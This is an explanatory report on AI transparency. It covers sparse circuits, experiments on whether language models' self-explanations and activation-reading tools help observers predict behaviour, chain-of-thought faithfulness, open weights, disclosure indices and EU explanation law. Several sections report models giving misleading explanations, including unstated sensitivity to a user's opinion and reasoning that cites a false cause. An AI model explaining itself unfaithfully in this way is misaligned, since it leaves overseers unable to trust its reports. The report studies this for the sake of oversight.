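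Making an existing model sparse would take less computation than training a new one. Deleting weights alone doesn't seem to make a model easier to read. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed up to 90% of the weights from a trained image model, and its circuits became slightly larger. Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their inner values. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other mark. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

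Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead approximate each table of weights in a trained model as the product of two tables that are mostly zeros. This method needs no second network and uses less than 1% of the data that comparable methods use. It also produced circuits with fewer connections, including in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. They replaced only one table at a time in that model, and replaced all 48 main tables only in the much smaller GPT-2, where they had to adjust the remaining weights afterwards. Their main tests measured whether circuits were small, sufficient and necessary, but a circuit can be all three even if nobody can say what its parts mean.

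## Do explanations and internal readings help predict a language model?

A language model's explanations of its own answers can help an observer predict its behaviour, mainly when the model judges cases that consist of a short list of facts. The explanations didn't help observers predict surprising behaviour in real conversations, and neither did three tools that read the numerical values inside the model. In most of the experiments, the observer was another language model. The one experiment with people found a very small benefit.

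### Measuring what an explanation adds

These experiments use the version of counterfactual simulation in which researchers choose the changed input and an observer predicts what the model will do. For example, a language model rejects a loan application and gives an explanation. The observer then predicts the model's answer to an application that differs in one or two facts, first without the explanation and then with it. Researchers call an explanation counterfactually simulatable to the extent that it improves these predictions.

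The first prediction matters because an observer can do well without any explanation, for example by expecting the model to repeat its answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure the normalised gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3. Out of 100 predictions, the observer makes 20 errors without explanations and 14 with them, so the explanations remove 30% of the errors. A rise from 50% to 56% is also six points, but the gain is only 0.12 because the explanations remove six errors out of 50. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means that the observer makes more errors with the explanations than without them.

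The measure becomes unstable when the observer already predicts accurately. At 95% accuracy, one more correct prediction in 100 counts as a gain of 0.2.

### Patients, employees and self-driving cars

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. In six of the datasets, the model read a short description of a person and made a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon quit. The seventh was about self-driving cars in unavoidable crashes.

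For the six datasets about people, the researchers paired each case with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two facts. This avoids the impossible cases that an automatic editing method had produced, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

Five language models acted as observers. Their predictions were right 64% to 75% of the time without explanations and 70% to 82% of the time with them, depending on the model being predicted. The normalised gain ranged from 11% for the smallest model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google. For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalised gain of 35%. Among the commercial models, larger ones didn't reliably produce better explanations of their own behaviour.

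Even with the best explanations, the observers were wrong almost one time in five. Some errors were unavoidable because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. But an ideal observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer to every question would have reached a gain of 78%, while the actual gain for that model was 36%.

For 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. These percentages may somewhat overstate how often explanations mislead, since they include cases where the observers would have been wrong without the explanation.

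One of the misleading explanations concerned a car with failed brakes. It could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that the car shouldn't turn towards people outside its path. The researchers then swapped the sexes. Swerving still meant turning towards people outside the car's path, so an observer who believed the explanation would expect GPT-5.2 to continue again. Instead it chose to swerve, killing the four men, who were now the ones crossing. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar reason and made the same switch.

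The principle in both models' explanations can't have determined both of their answers. The researchers recorded only one answer to each question, so chance may have played a part, but neither explanation described the choice as close to random.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year. Its explanation said this was mainly because she was a manager and didn't mention race or marital status, but it predicted the opposite for a divorced Black woman with the same job. Race and marital status both changed, so the example doesn't show which one mattered. Across the income dataset, changes in race or sex didn't make highly misleading explanations more common, but changes in education or occupation did, perhaps because their role is harder to put into words.

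### Does a model know something an outsider doesn't?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help an observer predict it better than another model's explanations do. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families, but only by about two to four percentage points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. Most of the benefit therefore came from content that another model could have written.

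The difference was large in some individual cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation mainly cited her short time at the company, while Sonnet's emphasized her low salary and junior position. In the second version, she had a higher degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly when they read that model's own explanation and incorrectly when they read the other model's.

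The explanations also made the observers less likely to predict changes that didn't happen. Without explanations, they predicted a new answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. With explanations, this fell to between 12% and 20%. The two strongest observers made this error less often to begin with, and their accuracy rose by about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. So the measured value of an explanation depends partly on the reader's weaknesses.

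### Surprising behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied a harder kind of prediction in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). They took prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots, and collected 30 replies to each. A stronger language model, the investigator, picked out unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find its cause.

For example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B about code that produces random numbers. The code multiplies a random fraction by a number named "max", rounds down and adds a number named "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, the results range from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies, claiming for instance that it ended at 9. When the investigator renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies.

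The researchers turned such experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". The edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points in the true claims and by at most 15 in the false ones. The false claims were hard to spot because they came from edits that the investigator had thought worth trying.

The main observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It then did the same with help from one of three tools. All of them read activations, the values that a network's units take while it processes a text:

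- An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations at a chosen word.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the learned features that are active at a chosen word, each with a short label.

The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, with two other observers for comparison. The score is the chance that an observer gives a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

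| Observer | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any observer's predictions, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The researchers also found no improvement with a second model, Qwen3-8B, or when they let Opus consult the tools more often.

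### Why the readings didn't help

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 true claims and found that the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the link for only three (0.6%). In the other cases, the observer had to infer the link from two ideas that appeared near each other, which it could mostly do from the conversation alone.

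The tools changed the observer's predictions, making some better and others worse. In one earlier trial, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. Opus had to judge the claim that Gemma would change its advice if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can write from models that can't. Opus lowered its probability from 50% to 25%, and the claim was false.

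In another trial, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in its instructions. From the conversation alone, Opus estimated a 56% probability that changing this default would change the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and lowered its estimate to 32%, but changing the default did change the behaviour.

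Tools like these helped in earlier experiments where researchers trained a behaviour into a model and asked an investigator to find it. For example, they trained a model to keep a word secret. If a tool detects a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, that concept is a good candidate for the secret word. This strategy doesn't help with the random-number mistake, because the words "max" and "min" already appear in the text and the difficulty is knowing that they matter.

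Karvonen and colleagues limited observers to tools that only read activations, because letting them change activations would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The results therefore provide little evidence about circuits and attribution graphs, which are meant to show how one part of a model affects another. Activations may also contain the missing links in a form that current tools don't extract.

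Researchers can see the effect of an edit by trying it, so they don't need a tool to predict it. Such tools would be more valuable for questions that researchers can't answer cleanly by making an edit, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues consider their result a bad sign for those cases, since the tools failed where researchers could check them.

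### Asking the model about the same behaviour

The models' own explanations did no better on these conversations. Karvonen and colleagues gave two models' explanations to five observers of different strengths, and none predicted better with them than from the conversation alone. The researchers then trained the two models on the investigator's findings. The new explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they were specific and confident but often wrong.

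In a separate test, users asked whether the author of an online post had behaved badly, and some added their own opinion. The researchers selected 150 cases in which this opinion had changed Qwen3-8B's answer. When asked to explain these answers, Qwen3-8B mentioned the user's opinion about 1% of the time. Opus 4.8, explaining the same answers from outside, attributed every one to the user's opinion, but it did the same in another 150 cases where the opinion had made no difference. Neither model's explanations would help anyone tell whether the opinion had changed an answer.

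Training worked better when the models only had to say whether an edit would change their behaviour. They became about as good at this as Opus. But a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so there was no sign that a model has special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues had found a small advantage of that kind, but they compared explanations that models write without special training, whereas here both models had learned from thousands of examples of the behaviour.

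### What people gain from explanations

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the test with 28 volunteers, all students with good English. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted its answer to the follow-up. In a second round, they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They had already seen the questions in the first round, which may explain part of both increases. With so few volunteers, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

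The volunteers' notes suggest that they predicted well when GPT-4 had stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, and struggled when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. Some explanations distracted them. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, so a volunteer inferred that it would call police work dangerous and abandoned a correct prediction.

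When language models took the volunteers' place, accuracy rose far more, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, but at least part of the weaker model's increase came from answering more questions. Unlike the volunteers, the models could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong answer. In one set of questions, the weaker model's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, mostly because it attempted 91% of the questions instead of 57%. On the questions it attempted, its accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin for the rest, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain roughly half as large as the reported one.

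### Reasoning, justifications and highlighted sentences

In June 2026, the same two researchers compared several kinds of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three small open-weight models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. An observer, GPT-5 mini, then had to predict each model's exact answer to a different question about the same passage.

The models generated some of the explanations, either as step-by-step reasoning before the answer or as a justification after it. Others were feature attributions, which a program produces by altering parts of the passage and recording how much the answer changes. The table shows how many percentage points each kind added to the observer's accuracy.

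| Explanation | Lowest and highest gain among the three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution in a language model's wording | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A single word gave the observer too little context, and more fluent wording didn't help. A plain template that quoted the sentence was much more useful.

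Step-by-step reasoning helped the observer a lot, mostly by revealing information about the passage. In one case, the observer had to predict a model's answer to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without help, it guessed that the model would answer 1890. After reading in the model's reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. That information would help predict any model that reads carefully. Accordingly, reasoning from Llama 3 8B added 24.0 points when the observer predicted Llama and still added 18.2 on average when the observer predicted the other two models.

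### Why the results differ

The choice of model isn't the main reason for the conflicting results. Qwen3-8B's explanations removed 29% of the observers' errors in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues and none in the one by Karvonen and colleagues, although the second team ran the model without written reasoning.

But the tasks were very different. A patient in the first experiment was a list of about ten facts, so an explanation that picks out the important ones gives an observer a fair idea of what will happen if one changes. A real conversation contains hundreds of details that might matter, down to the name of a variable. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviour that a strong language model had failed to predict, so the obvious explanations had probably failed already. And a model that could report that the names "max" and "min" were causing an error might not have made the error.

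The gain depends on the subject, even when the format stays the same. Mayne and colleagues found an average gain of 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the car dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30%, so observers would have done better to ignore its explanations. The gain also shrank when the researchers allowed the second case to differ in up to five facts instead of one.

A lender that uses a language model to assess application forms could run Mayne and colleagues' test on its own past applications before showing the model's explanations to anyone. To find out whether a smaller debt would have changed a refusal, the lender should still give the model the same application with the smaller debt, preferably several times, instead of relying on the explanation.

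### What written reasoning reveals

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the model calculates every word with its weights, and the text records very little of that calculation, so it isn't a trace like the one for the logistic regression.

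Written reasoning can reveal facts that a model noticed, as in the questions about Wikipedia passages, but it isn't always the most useful text to read. Mayne and colleagues found that observers learned more from the explanations that Qwen models wrote for users, which averaged 135 words, than from the models' reasoning, which averaged 722. One possible reason is that the researchers asked for the important factors in the explanation but didn't ask for them in the reasoning.

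The reasoning can also give the wrong cause. Karvonen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies.

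In other cases, the reasoning leaves out the decision altogether. A user asked the same model for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". In 29 of 30 replies, the model described the real Wilson, who sought peace. In 27 of the 30 chains of thought, it planned the story's geopolitics without mentioning how it would portray him. When the investigator replaced Wilson's name with an invented one, the president sought peace in only 3 of 30 replies.

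## What do published weights, documents and legal explanations reveal?

Published weights let outsiders run a model and examine every number in it, but most of the numbers still have no known meaning. Company documents mainly cover how developers built and tested a model, and the explanations that European courts require cover individual decisions. A person can get any one of these without the others.

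### What outsiders can check

*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the outside of a language model, which includes its outputs and their probabilities, from the inside, which includes its weights and architecture. The table divides access into four degrees.

| What outsiders get | What they can check | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How the model responds to any input they try | How close it came to a different output |
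| Outputs with probabilities | Small effects of a change in the input | How the model calculates the probabilities |
| Weights | Every step of the arithmetic, and what happens if they switch off a part | What the developer trained the model on |
| Weights, training data and code | Whether a certain text was in the data, and whether the same training gives a similar model | What most of the weights mean |

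A journalist can test a model for bias using only its outputs, by submitting the same loan application under two names. But language models usually pick their words partly at random, so small differences are hard to detect. If the second name raised the chance of a refusal from 60% to 66%, the journalist would need about 1,000 replies to each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the company also supplied the probability of each possible one-word answer, one reply to each version would be enough.

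Researchers who have a model's weights can search for circuits in it. They also know which model they are testing, because a downloaded copy stays the same even if the company updates the model behind its website.

The strongest models are at the closed end of this scale. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which ranks models by ability. The public can use Fable 5.2 but can't download its weights. OpenAI limited a cybersecurity model to vetted users, so most people can't see its outputs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September, the top four models on the same index were closed and the next four were open-weight.

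Few developers publish everything needed to rebuild a model. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information the Open Source Initiative requires for a model to count as open source. Mozilla also describes a public consortium in Switzerland that released its model's weights, data and training code.

### Why weights aren't enough

A model is no longer secret once its weights can be downloaded, but it is still complex. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, all of them unlabelled numbers. Publishing SCHUFA's points table made it understandable only because the table was already simple.

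Hohensinner and colleagues explain that a model's weights store knowledge from the training data but don't link back to it. If an open-weight model gives dangerous medical advice, a researcher can't use the weights to look up which document the advice came from. They argue that investigating such questions requires both the weights and the data.

### Use, data, model and decision

Organisations can disclose at least four kinds of information:

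- whether they are using AI at all;
- what data they trained the model on, and which facts about a person it uses;
- what the model is like, including its size, design, weights and test results;
- why the model produced a particular output about a particular person.

Disclosing one kind of information may reveal nothing about the others. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, according to the European Commission. A developer can comply by adding a one-line notice to its chatbot while keeping everything else secret. A lender could tell an applicant exactly which change would have reversed a refusal without publishing its model.

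Technical standards also tend to treat transparency as giving people information. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI vocabulary, defines a system as transparent if the relevant people can get appropriate information about it. It defines predictability separately, as a property that lets people make reliable assumptions about the system's output. The lender that approves loans by hashing names could therefore be transparent without being predictable if it published its rule, and a familiar black box could be predictable even if people couldn't get appropriate information about it. The words "relevant" and "appropriate" are open to interpretation, so a company might argue that only its regulator needs the details.

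IEEE 7001, a standard for autonomous systems such as robots, is more specific about who should get what. It has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale starts at 0, for no transparency, and goes up to 5. For users, the levels are roughly:

1. a manual that describes how the system behaves in different situations;
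2. interactive training;
3. a way to ask why the system just did something;
4. a way to ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation;
5. continuous explanations adapted to the user.

A care robot that answers questions well but keeps poor records could reach level 4 for its users and only level 1 for accident investigators. A robot controlled by a neural network could also reach level 4 if a separate program answered the questions. The standard requires the information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour, but the experiments on language models suggest this would be hard to guarantee.

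### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what developers of large, general-purpose models reveal. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it after release. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information.

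| Edition | Average score | Highest score | How the researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 | From what companies had already published |
| 2024 | 58 | 85 | From reports that companies submitted |
| 2025 | 41 | 95 | From companies' reports, or their own research for six companies |

The scores don't show a clear trend, because the method changed each time. In 2024 companies could earn points by publishing new information in their reports, and did so for 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025 the researchers replaced many indicators and made several stricter, which may explain part of the fall from 58 to 41. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's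 *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so outsiders can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorized answers.

Companies that publish weights aren't necessarily open about anything else. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. The five developers of open-weight models averaged about 50, compared with 35 for the other eight, but their average falls to 39 without IBM, which scored 95.

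Even IBM's score is weak evidence that its models are transparent in the sense of being understandable, because a company could satisfy every indicator with a model whose inner workings nobody can follow.

### What European law requires

Article 13 of the AI Act is meant to inform the organisations that use a system, which the law calls deployers, rather than the people it is used to judge. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. If a bank bought a credit-scoring network, the provider would have to give these instructions to the bank but not to the applicants it refused.

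This article doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Standards bodies had published only one of them by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament keeps up to date. Private lenders whose systems are on the market by December 2027 won't have to comply unless their design changes significantly.

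According to RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, Article 86 lets affected people ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Lawmakers didn't postpone this article, but it depends on the postponed rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

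The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in the case of a customer known as CK. An Austrian phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", an explanation that an Austrian court found insufficient.

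A court in Vienna then asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert's answer included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To let her check this, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

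In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Handing over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. A company also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

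A lender that uses a neural network could therefore probably comply by giving applicants accurate counterfactuals. A surrogate model might not be enough, because the explanation has to describe what the lender actually did, and a surrogate can match the network's outputs while using different inputs.

The ruling doesn't clearly settle whether a points table would be enough by itself. The Court of Justice objected to complex formulas, although its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), leaves out the word "complex". Its objection to listing every step isn't limited to complex procedures, but the judges' reason was that such a list wouldn't be concise and intelligible. A table of twelve additions with named criteria is arguably both.

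### What people want to know

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 400 people about generative AI, which produces text or images. Respondents in three groups rated the importance of 13 kinds of information and said whether the AI tools they used provided each one. The gap in the table is the average importance rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, minus the percentage of respondents who said the information was available.

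| | Users | Builders of AI products | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 250 | 94 | 56 |
| Said current practices reflect their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Knew of or had used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Gap for how confident the AI is in its answer | 55 | 29 | 30 |

Published weights would be little help with what the three groups wanted. All three cared most about accuracy and privacy. Builders were more likely than users to prioritize understanding how a system works, while users placed more importance on sources for the AI's answers than the other groups did. When a scenario involved a health question, the share of users who wanted to know what the system shouldn't be used for rose from 12% to 44%.

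The gaps measure what people believe is available, which may differ from what companies publish. System cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, are often public, but most users had never heard of them. The researchers also left out people who didn't know whether something was available, which for independent audits meant 121 of the 400. They recruited policymakers mainly through personal contacts, so the comparison between groups is only rough.

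### The costs of exposure

People can use a published scoring rule to raise their scores without becoming more creditworthy, as borrowers do when they ask for higher credit limits. Someone with three recent credit enquiries can see from SCHUFA's table that a fourth would take away all their remaining points for that criterion, and wait a few months before making it. The damage depends on the criteria, and a lender loses little by publishing a rule if people can raise their scores only by paying their debts.

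Competitors can copy a published model, but keeping a small model secret doesn't protect it very well either. Suppose a lender keeps its logistic regression secret, but its online form shows each applicant's probability of default. A competitor who knows the type of model enters an applicant with no late payments, no debt and no time in their job. The form shows 11.9%, which converts to a score of −2.0. With one late payment, it shows 21.4%, or −1.3, so each late payment adds 0.7. Two more queries reveal the other two weights. If the form showed only "accept" or "refuse", the competitor would need many more queries and still couldn't recover the probabilities. A large network is much harder to reconstruct this way. A competitor can train an imitation on its outputs, whereas publishing the weights gives everyone an exact copy.

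A model can also reveal information about the people in its training data. A lender's nearest-neighbours model contains the files of past borrowers, so the lender can't publish the whole model without publishing their data. Language models don't store documents this way, but they sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word. Hohensinner and colleagues report that there is no general way to erase someone's data from a trained language model, and a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

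Secrecy also does harm, because it hides a company's errors along with its methods. Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a score that suggested very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal rated her as not creditworthy. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information she got was wrong, but she couldn't check it without knowing more about the calculation. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues more generally that people can't challenge mistaken decisions made by obscure algorithms if they don't know the reasons.

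As a compromise, the Court of Justice ruled that a company that claims a trade secret, or wants to protect other people's data, must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore can't keep a general rule that trade secrets override the right to an explanation. Such a review allows an official to find errors without giving the formula to competitors, but it can take a long time. CK won her case against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, and more than five years later the Vienna court still had to decide what the company must tell her.
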